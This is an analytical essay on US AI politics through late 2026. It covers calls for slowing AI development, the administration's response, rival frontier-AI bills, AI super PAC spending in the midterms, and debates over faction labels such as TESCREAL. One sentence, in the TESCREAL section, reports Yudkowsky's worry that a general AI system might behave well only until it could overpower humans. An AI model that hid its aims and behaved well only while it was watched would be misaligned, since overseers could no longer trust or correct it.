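Support for slowing AI development grew inside the industry during the legal dispute. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not demand an immediate pause.

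Amodei went further on 12 September and called for a slowdown, which many rationalists had wanted for years. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who were also among the most powerful people in AI, publicly supported him.

The administration rejected the idea within days. Sacks told the companies to slow down by themselves and questioned the independence of the evaluator METR, Constantin reported. On 14 September Trump told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax". On social media he compared the fear of AI to "Russiagate" and his impeachments, according to Scribner.

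The Defense Department blamed effective altruism, as Hegseth had already done in February. The department's "Americanism, not effective altruism" post came from the account of its chief technology officer, a position Michael holds. Scribner reported that Michael, on Fox News, traced the calls for AI safety to an ideology he considered "pretty dystopian". The post belonged to a wider series of memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the series.

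Effective altruists funded much of the early work on AI safety, so there was some reason to target them. But the label "effective altruist" poorly describes the people who wanted a slowdown in September. Altman, Musk and Hassabis don't belong to the movement, and Amodei doesn't identify with it.

Forlini interprets the campaign as an attempt to discredit a much broader public anxiety before it leads to legislation. If that was the aim, the campaign had little visible success. She cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Some Republicans in Congress were also unpersuaded. On 15 September, the day after Trump's remarks to Huang, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on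 their AI bill.

Anthropic's own legislative work disappointed some of its allies. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might even make the release of a dangerous model legally harder to stop.

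Amodei asked for much more in his November essay. He wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He also proposed that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he still opposed a general pause. Sacks again called this regulatory capture. The essay addresses much of Hashim's criticism, but the October draft is better evidence of what Anthropic was then willing to put into law.

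Such a wait could use up most of America's roughly three-month lead over the best Chinese open-weight model. The actual loss would be smaller, because people could continue the research without the new model.

### The bills of December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on frontier AI that were before Congress by early December. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator that would have AI models tested and could block dangerous ones.

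| Bill | Sponsors | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties; power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

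None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Supporters of preemption had asked for a ten-year override in 2025 and a three-year one in June 2026, so the AI safety camp and the states had clearly gained ground. But none of the bills is law. Any that Congress doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in early January will lapse, and Trump could veto any that pass. If the SAFE AI Act became law, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

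### How much ideology explains

The administration has moved much closer to the AI safety camp in its actions than in its language. Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's requirement of approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They also report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Sacks, the Tech Right's most prominent adviser, had ridiculed an approval system as a "DMV for AI", but he has lost this argument for now.

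Security interests explain this change better than ideology does. On 7 April 2026, a month after the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a risk, the company announced that it would deploy its new Mythos model to find and fix software flaws. Even officials who don't believe in an AI takeover could worry about an enemy having such a model. On 17 April, Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

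At the end of June, Anthropic settled another dispute with the administration, over access to its Fable model (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026, *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart*). Dislike of effective altruism was probably not the administration's main motive, since it kept making deals with the company it had called the movement's worst example.

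Ideology had more influence on the attacks themselves. It helped make Anthropic an enemy when other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms, and it gave officials a name for opponents who had little else in common. It probably also affected the early decisions, such as the repeal of Biden's order. But business interests and ordinary Republican distrust of regulation favored the same decisions, so nobody can say how much each of the three mattered.

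The evidence for market fears is weaker. The fear for AI shares that Forlini reports fits officials' hostility to Amodei's proposals, but not their attempt to cut one of the country's most valuable AI companies off from every military contractor or their tightening of chip rules in November.

Personal access mattered most where one official or the president could decide alone. Former investors helped write the Action Plan, and Huang repeatedly pressed Trump for the chip sales Trump later allowed. Amodei told his staff that Anthropic was suffering partly because it had not supported Trump. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had given $25 million to Trump's super PAC in the months before OpenAI won its Pentagon deal. That timing doesn't show that the money bought the contract, since OpenAI had also accepted terms Anthropic refused.

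Access also did not always get founders and investors what they wanted. Trump imposed the $100,000 visa fee, which many founders opposed, and almost all senators ignored the investors' main request. Sacks left the White House in March, weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos, so it is hard to tell whether his departure or the new model did more to bring about the testing.

No federal statute backs the administration's approval system, so the administration could drop it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order. The main American laws written specifically for frontier labs are still state laws in California and New York, and the Tech Right has been trying to override them since 2025.

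## Faction money in the 2026 elections

In August 2025, a month after the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, investors and OpenAI's president launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. It supports a single set of light federal rules that would override state AI laws. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Rival groups soon formed, and by November 2026 AI super PACs had spent on races for 68 House and Senate seats.

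### Who pays and how the money moves

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of the newsletter's campaign-finance tracker, puts the network's receipts at $80.8 million. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them, so four people supplied about 93 per cent of that. The network claimed more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may be money held by Build American AI, an affiliated non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors.

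The lead committee passes money to Think Big, which spends on Democrats, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans, and buys almost no candidate advertisements itself. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that it sent each group $10 million between December 2025 and February 2026, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports another $10 million to each that spring. A viewer who sees Think Big's name on an advertisement must follow these transfers to trace the money to Andreessen.

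Separate committees also let the same donors tell each party's voters what they want to hear. Fortune (2026) reported that in the Illinois Democratic primaries of March 2026, AI and crypto groups mostly promised to fight Trump and support liberal policies. Brockman, who helped fund Think Big, had also recently donated to Trump's super PAC.

The Public First network also has an arm for each party. Former congressman Brad Carson leads the Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, and another former congressman, Chris Stewart, leads the Republican arm, Defending Our Values. Anthropic has given $40 million to the affiliated non-profit, Public First Action, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Gage's publisher, the Higher Ground Institute, is linked to Higher Ground Labs, which invests in technology for progressive campaigns. Anthropic made its first $20 million gift in February, saying it didn't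 want to "sit on the sidelines", KERA News (2026) reported.

Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million himself, and Anthropic researchers gave to its super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the company's millions on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for a non-profit's lobbying frees its other money for campaigns.

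Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together run a separate populist effort to make AI money a liability for any politician who benefits from it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Guardrails Alliance* that the group started in June with $5 million from technology workers and unions. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Gold (2026) reports in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that in October the related group Guardrails Action warned candidates to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety rules.

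Most of the advertising in these campaigns avoided AI. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes a library of more than 175 advertisements from AI super PACs, most of which don't discuss AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found the same in Texas, where an American Mission commercial came no closer to the subject than a promise to "promote and advance American innovation". Exceptions included a Kansas commercial that praised AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. But a candidate who wins on promises about policing and the cost of living has no mandate to override state AI laws, even if the donors expect the candidate to vote for it.

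Gage reports that Transformer's tracker showed $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused super PACs by 6 November. The industry's side spent $27.9 million of that, and safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million. Citation Needed's later figure for Leading the Future alone is $37.6 million. The trackers cover different sets of committees, and post-election reports weren't due until 3 December, so the November totals are provisional. Even on the higher figure, the industry's opponents seem to have spent more on federal candidates. But Chenoweth counted more than $20 million in state races by August, mostly from Meta and Google, and adding that would probably put the industry ahead.

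These sums are small by the standards of American elections. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* puts outside spending on House and Senate races at $3.69 billion, so the AI groups' $72.3 million was about 2 per cent of it.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Nearly a third of the AI super PACs' money went into one Democratic primary, for New York's 12th District in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million trying to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. It spent nothing against any other candidate in the election cycle. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Fortune (2026) put the total on his side at $19 million, presumably because it included allied groups such as You Can Push Back, which the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds.

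Bores had predicted that his opponents wouldn't attack him over AI, because polls showed that the public wanted rules. But the first advertisement, a 42-second spot described in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), attacked him over the RAISE Act. Later ones attacked his former job at Palantir, whose software helps the government find and deport immigrants, even though Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of Leading the Future's announced backers. Bores said he had left the company over its immigration work.

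In June, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 per cent of the vote. The attacks may not explain his loss, since his supporters outspent his attackers by about two to one. Lasher was also a strong candidate for other reasons, having once worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports a claim from Bores's side that the attacks helped him by lifting him from single digits in the polls. Nobody can test that claim without knowing how he would have done if the industry had ignored him.

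The result did little for the industry's policies, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and, unlike Bores, supports a moratorium on data centres. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, wrote in a news report reposted by the AI safety group Encode that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have backed Bores. The network's best defence is that its spending was really aimed at other politicians, who now know that writing an AI law may bring $8 million of advertising against them, though they may also have noticed that it brings $15 million or more in support.

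### November's results

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November and flipped more than 40 House seats. Gage says Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina, and lost all of them.

This count needs two corrections. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) shows that the network's $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina went to her primary, which she won. Gage's list of the network's wins also includes Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, listed separately from the candidates in safe seats. The table shows the November results for Moskowitz and the other candidates Gage names, except Leading the Future's candidates in safe seats.

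| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Won: Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | Lost: Darline Graham (South Carolina, Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |
| Public First | Won: Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | Won: Pete Ricketts (Nebraska, Senate). Lost: Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (both Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |

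All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever network supported them. The two networks backed opposing candidates in the race between Moskowitz and Singer, which the Democrat won with the industry's support. A candidate's party predicts these results much better than the source of the AI money does.

The industry spent far more on Graham than on any other candidate in the November election. Leading the Future spent $5.2 million backing her, according to Citation Needed's latest count, including $2.5 million from Building the Future, a committee it created late in the campaign to support data centres. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

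Every candidate the populists targeted appears to have lost. Gage credits Tomorrow Together with defeating six candidates and Guardrails Alliance with defeating five. Both groups targeted Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, so ten people lost in all. Nine were Republicans, and the other was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles.

### What the money changed

The groups mostly chose targets in competitive races, in a year when Republicans were losing such races. Suppose that each of the populists' ten targets already had an 80 per cent chance of losing. If the results were independent, all ten would lose about 11 per cent of the time, or 35 per cent if each had a 90 per cent chance. A national swing also makes results move together, which makes all ten losses more likely. Gage also warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic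 wave. Gomez is the only target whose defeat the wave doesn't explain.

Husted's race is a better test because crypto groups spent more than $64 million to help him and defeat the Democrat, Sherrod Brown. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together's autumn campaign against Husted and a Kansas senator cost $2.5 million in total. If advertising decided the race, each dollar from the populists must have been at least 25 times as effective as a dollar from crypto, so it is much more likely that voters had other reasons.

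Safe seats can similarly make the industry look more successful than it is, because a committee can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself, claimed to have backed the winner in about 92 per cent of its races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated those races by how competitive they were. Fairshake's side won all 74 in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were in doubt. About half of its $154.5 million supported losers.

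The AI networks also had strong records in primaries. By the summer, 25 of Leading the Future's 26 candidates whose primaries were over had won, according to a CNBC report reposted by Rep. Lieu's office, and Public First had lost only with Bores. Many of these candidates were favourites, but the money had its best chance of making a difference in primaries, where voters can't choose by party and often know little about the candidates. In a 2018 review of 49 field experiments, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman estimated that campaign contact and advertising had on average no effect on whom people chose in general elections, but they found more evidence of an effect in primaries.

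Sledge found that the networks put $50.7 million into primaries, while only 5 per cent of their direct spending by late October had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future still had $34 million that month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and finished the campaign with just over $20 million. Its managers may have been saving money for 2028, as they now say, or they may have concluded that their support would hurt candidates. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

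Some evidence suggests that the money had become a liability. Andrews used it against Graham, and Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), which quotes Semafor. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator who had defied White House pressure to drop an AI bill, attacked AI super PACs and won his state Senate contest in June. But candidates who attack unpopular donors in a good year for their party, or in a friendly district, might have won anyway. A proper test would compare the swing in races with AI money to the swing in similar races without it.

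### Public opinion and the data-centre votes

The industry's advertisers had good reason to talk about something other than AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, held that view, while 8 per cent thought development was too slow. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, which is in line with the 63 per cent in the Politico poll that Forlini cites. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reported a CNN poll from the same month in which more than 75 per cent had fears about the growth of AI.

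Such polls show what people think when a pollster raises the subject, but not what decides their vote. NBC's exit poll came closer to measuring the second, with 56 per cent of voters saying AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. However, voters can call any number of issues major, and the figure doesn't show how many would have voted differently without those issues.

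The votes on data centres are harder to dismiss because people were deciding on the issue directly. Voters opposed the industry in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, by an average margin of 49 points, according to Fortune. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, put conditions on large developers that want tax breaks. These towns aren't a random sample, since measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have organised, but a 49-point margin is much larger than organisation alone could produce.

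Opponents of data centres complain mainly about electricity bills, water and air pollution, which would matter just as much if the models were perfectly aligned. The votes therefore don't show that the public has joined the AI safety camp. Anthropic needs data centres as much as OpenAI does, so a voter who wants to stop one from being built isn't siding with Amodei over Altman.

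## Do three factions describe the field?

The three factions leave out some people involved in AI politics, such as a voter in Ohio who wants to keep a data centre out of town or a researcher who studies racial bias in face recognition. Some critics therefore think there should be more categories. Others think there should be fewer, because they regard the rationalists and the accelerationists as two wings of one movement.

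### The case for a single ideology

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect the Singularity to create a far better world, and modern cosmists hope that people will merge with machines and spread through space.

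Torres, a former longtermist, set out the argument in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The seven movements appeared one after another from the late 1980s, and many people shaped several of them. Yudkowsky and Bostrom, for instance, were part of the Extropian circle before Yudkowsky started LessWrong and Bostrom helped inspire longtermism. In Torres's account, all seven look forward to a future in which technology ends scarcity and death and fills space with "posthuman" minds, and AGI is the quickest way to get there. Doomers fear that AGI will destroy this future, while accelerationists expect AGI to bring it about. Andreessen, at least, accepted the label, and for a while he described himself in his Twitter profile as a "TESCREAList".

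*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the paper in which Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and tried to change who had children. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it possible in theory to "improve" people within one generation. Transhumanism links the two, since early transhumanists included the biologist Julian Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres also think the old prejudices survived, and point to the movements' preoccupation with IQ. Torres cites a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in the 1990s and apologised for in 2023.

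Henry Farrell compared the camps to religious sects in an essay for The Economist in late 2023. In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, he recalls the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon, who wanted a religion of progress under a 21-member "Council of Newton" and whose followers split into feuding sects. Farrell thinks AI's engineers have done the same. Both sides took from Vinge the belief that superhuman machines will soon end ordinary history, but disagree about whether to welcome or dread it. He counts 113 uses of "we believe" in Andreessen's manifesto.

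Ozy Brennan's reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, appeared in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. It grants that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share some unusual assumptions, among them that human minds aren't unique and that our descendants should settle the stars. Republicans and Democrats likewise both believe in elections, but nobody can use that to predict how a senator will vote. Yudkowsky wants governments to halt AI research, and Andreessen considers such a halt a form of murder. Torres has also called for a moratorium, perhaps a permanent one, and so is closer to Yudkowsky on the main policy question than Andreessen is.

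The eugenic ancestry is weak evidence against the argument about AI. Galton also invented the statistical measure of correlation, and Ronald Fisher, another eugenicist, devised many of the methods used in drug trials, but that is no reason to reject a trial's results. Instrumental convergence is likewise a sound or unsound argument regardless of who first made it, and Brennan points out that many effective altruists accept the danger from AI without accepting transhumanism. The history matters more to how far we should trust the group's judgement. If a dozen people absorbed their assumptions from the same mailing list, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among a dozen people who formed their views independently.

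Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on history. Engineers test a product against its purpose, for example by loading a bridge with the weight it must carry. A system that is supposed to do everything has no specific purpose to test against, so no set of tests can establish that it is safe. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build systems for well-defined tasks. Yudkowsky also doubts that tests can show a general system to be safe, but his reason is that it might behave well only until it could overpower humans.

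Farrell's comparison helps to explain why people with so much in common are so bitter towards each other. It is less fair to their beliefs, because some of their predictions about AI agents and automated research have turned out to be testable. He also complained that the quarrel crowded out everything else. At the British government's AI summit in November 2023, other topics ended up in a sideshow called the "AI Fringe". The quarrel may well have this effect at summits, but it doesn't seem to have it on the public. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and America, published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk didn't make people less worried about AI's immediate harms.

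### AI ethics and the left-wing populists

AI ethics researchers study harms that AI already causes, especially to people who are poor or face discrimination. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified people as male or female from photographs. The worst misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Researchers in this field usually trace such failures to social inequality as well as bad engineering. A more accurate program would help women who are now misidentified, but the question of whether the police should use it on them would remain.

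In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) contrast AI ethics with AI safety, then argue that the contrast is misleading. They find that safety researchers mostly reason like utilitarians, who try to do the most good for the most people, including people not yet born, while ethics researchers give priority to those who are already worse off. The two groups also disagree about how likely an uncontrollable AI is, with ethics researchers considering it extremely unlikely in the foreseeable future.

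Their quarrel became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, published the letter that Musk signed, which called for a six-month pause and gathered more than 30,000 signatures. Ethics researchers objected that it focused on speculative dangers and neglected the harm companies were already doing to workers and minorities. Safety researchers say that attending only to present harms is like rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic. Yet both groups distrust companies' promises and support many of the same rules, such as impact assessments.

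Bristow and colleagues worry that people who sort themselves into two sides lose their "surprising validators", the members who can tell their own side that the other has a point. They list nine basic disagreements about AI, including whether it will soon do most paid work and whether open models will be dangerous. If each had only two answers, there would be 512 combinations. Most of these have few adherents, because people who give one answer tend to give certain others, but two labels still can't describe all the combinations people hold. Bristow and colleagues also use the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a general concept and a particular conception of it. Almost everyone accepts the concept of AI safety. The TESCREAL critics are attacking one conception of it, in which AGI is humanity's destiny, and someone can reject that conception and still care about safety.

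Gage, of the Higher Ground Institute, divides the field into six factions: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. The Pragmatists shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns. Gage doesn't give accelerationists their own faction, which is reasonable because little of the e/acc movement is left.

The AI populists are on the left. Gage writes that they start from the question of who has power, whereas every other faction starts from what AI is. They think most people are open to the technology but object to a few billionaires controlling it and to the corruption and climate damage that come with it. They treat job losses, deepfakes and surveillance as real harms and also as a way to recruit people to a larger campaign against concentrated wealth. They push mainly for a moratorium on data centres, which they hope will give time to write proper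 rules. Some prefer a "token tax", presumably a charge on the small units of text that models process, to get the labs to negotiate.

A moratorium is a blunt way to redistribute power, because a company that can't build in one county may build in the next. It also divides the unions. Construction workers want the jobs, while a teachers' union and a professors' association have funded the Guardrails Alliance. Separately, actors and screenwriters are fighting for consent and payment when companies train models on their work.

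### The quarrel inside the right

The MAGA populists support Trump but distrust large technology companies. Their best-known voice on AI is Steve Bannon, who was Trump's chief strategist in 2017 and now hosts a political podcast. He quarrelled with Musk over visas for skilled workers in December 2024, before Trump returned to office. People like Bannon think AI resembles the offshoring of factories, in which owners kept the profits and workers lost their livelihoods. Many populists also remember that the big platforms banned Trump in 2021, and they don't want the same companies to control a more powerful technology.

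In *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, Nicastro (2026) groups these populists with religious conservatives in a camp he calls the Skeptics. They worry about families, children and local communities as well as jobs. The fear for children has become more concrete since September 2025, when parents told a Senate panel led by Josh Hawley that chatbots had contributed to their teenagers' suicides. The Skeptics want to limit minors' access to chatbots and restrict data centres. Nicastro admits that they are vaguer about jobs, because the obvious remedies are awkward for Republicans. He includes Governor Ron DeSantis, whom Musk and Sacks supported for president in 2023.

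JD Vance tried to reconcile the tech and populist camps at an Andreessen Horowitz conference on 18 March 2025. He called himself "a proud member of both tribes" and denied that they had to clash. He argued that both had the same enemy, cheap labour. In his view, a company that can hire cheaply abroad or bring in low-paid immigrants has little reason to buy better machines. If it has to pay American wages, it will invest in equipment that makes each worker more productive, and wages can then rise. NOTUS's *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism* quotes him asking both groups not to mistake the failure of globalisation for "a failure of innovation".

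The first half of this argument has good support. In 1964 the United States ended a programme that had brought in Mexican farm workers on temporary contracts. The economists Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel later found that growers who lost these workers turned to machines where they could. But farm wages rose no faster in the states that had relied on the programme than elsewhere. Whether workers gain depends on whether machines help or replace them, and Bannon's followers fear that AI will replace workers. Vance was also asking the founders in his audience to give up some of the immigration they wanted.

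Ehrett (2026), in *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, declared the partnership over, dating both its start and its end to 2025. In a talk he describes from February of that year, Katherine Boyle of Andreessen Horowitz proposed that technology should "make America pro-family again" by making it easier to work from home, lowering the cost of education and promoting wholesome material online. A year later, Ehrett saw social conservatives in a secondary role. In his account, abortion pills were easier to get, online gambling was spreading, a "new eugenics" was on the rise in Silicon Valley, and the government was promoting AI that much of the public disliked.

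He thinks the break was inevitable because the two sides disagree about what a person is. Many religious conservatives see dependence on others, the body one is born with and even death as part of human life, and believe a good society helps people live well within those limits. Transhumanists see the same limits as problems to solve. This explains why Boyle's list of useful products didn't satisfy people who objected to the purpose behind them.

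Still, "dead" is too strong a word for what looks like an unhappy coalition. AI investors had little to do with several of the defeats he lists, such as wider access to abortion pills. Social conservatives have also won some things. In May 2025 Trump signed a law against sexual deepfakes that many of them wanted, and when he moved against state AI laws that December, he exempted child safety from the federal override he asked Congress to pass. The populists got the $100,000 visa fee. The technologists seem to win when AI is at stake and often lose otherwise.

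On 15 September 2026, Bannon appeared at a Washington event that also featured Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, would join them. But Sanders wanted Congress to act and Bannon preferred an order from Trump, according to Shepard and Birnbaum (2026), in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*. Bannon argued that legislation would be complicated and slow. He was right, but an order would require persuading Trump, who had called the danger from AI a hoax the day before the event.

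Even people who agree that the right is divided disagree about who belongs where. Nicastro, describing the Skeptics, quotes an adviser to the Alliance for a Better Future, a socially conservative group. Gage calls the same group pro-AI and lists it as an ally of Leading the Future, the super PAC network of Andreessen and Brockman. One of them may be wrong, or the group may want strict rules for children's chatbots and light rules for everything else. Assigning each organisation to a single faction would not capture that mix of positions.

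### People who cross the lines

Some of the most powerful people in the dispute don't fit a single camp either. Musk pays for Republican campaigns while supporting a slowdown that Trump rejects, and Altman has changed his requests to government several times.

Vitalik Buterin crosses factional lines for more settled reasons. He founded d/acc and is optimistic about technology, but Truthdig names him as the main funder of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. These positions look contradictory only if people are sorted by whether they want AI development to go faster or slower.

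Peter Thiel supplied much of the Singularity Institute's early money and now attacks its founder, Yudkowsky. In lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025, he said the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science. According to The Washington Post, he named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples. Apart from the theology, his argument resembles Verdon's about who would enforce a halt, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses.

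Thiel may have changed less than the people he funded. When he was giving them money, they hoped to build a safe superintelligence themselves, and now they want everybody to stop. Someone who wanted faster progress all along could easily support the first plan and hate the second.

### Preemption, chip exports and a slowdown

If the camps are a good guide to behaviour, knowing someone's camp should reveal where they stand on particular issues. The table compares five people's positions on preemption, chip exports and a slowdown.

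| Person | Overriding state AI laws | Selling advanced AI chips to China | Slowing AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | For | For | Against government limits; told the labs to slow down by themselves |
| Sam Altman | For a single federal framework | Doubted in 2025 that export controls would work | For, since September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Opposed the ten-year moratorium on state laws | Against | For |
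| Steve Bannon | Against | Against | Signed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe |
| Josh Hawley | Against | Against; introduced a bill to ban exports | Wants tests before release |

Three issues with two answers each allow eight combinations, but Amodei, Bannon and Hawley give nearly the same answers, and Sacks gives the opposite ones. Dividing people by whether they would restrain the industry predicts these positions almost as well as sorting them into six factions, and Altman is the only clear exception.

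However, five prominent people are not a random sample, and each issue attracted supporters no camp would have predicted. The clearest example is the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws. Gage describes a "horseshoe" in which Sanders and Elizabeth Warren were on the same side as Bannon, Hawley and Rand Paul, a libertarian who rarely favours regulation. More than 290 state lawmakers had also objected to the moratorium, most of them presumably to defend their own powers, whatever they believed about superintelligence.

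On chips, a company's market position often predicted its stance better than its ideology did. In 2025 Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks proposed making chipmakers offer their best products to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia and Sacks opposed the idea. Anthropic supported it, but so did Microsoft, whose chief executive had said he wasn't worried about AGI at all. Microsoft buys enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips and would have gained priority over Chinese buyers. AI ethics research doesn't clearly indicate who should get the chips.

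The three camps describe people's positions best on whether to slow AI development, because that issue depends most directly on what people think advanced AI will do. Rationalists mostly want a slowdown, and accelerationists and most of the Tech Right don't. Musk and Altman are exceptions, and some supporters of a slowdown reject the rationalists' reasoning, such as Torres, who wants a moratorium but regards longtermism as dangerous.

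Camps are therefore a good guide to the arguments committed people will make, and a fair guide to how they will act. They are a poor guide to Congress, where most members belong to no camp and a bill needs votes from people who support it for different reasons. A coalition can also break up when the issue changes. Amodei and Bannon agree on all three issues in the table, but Bannon has joined progressive Democrats in seeking restrictions on data centres, as The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers* reported, and Anthropic needs data centres to train its models.
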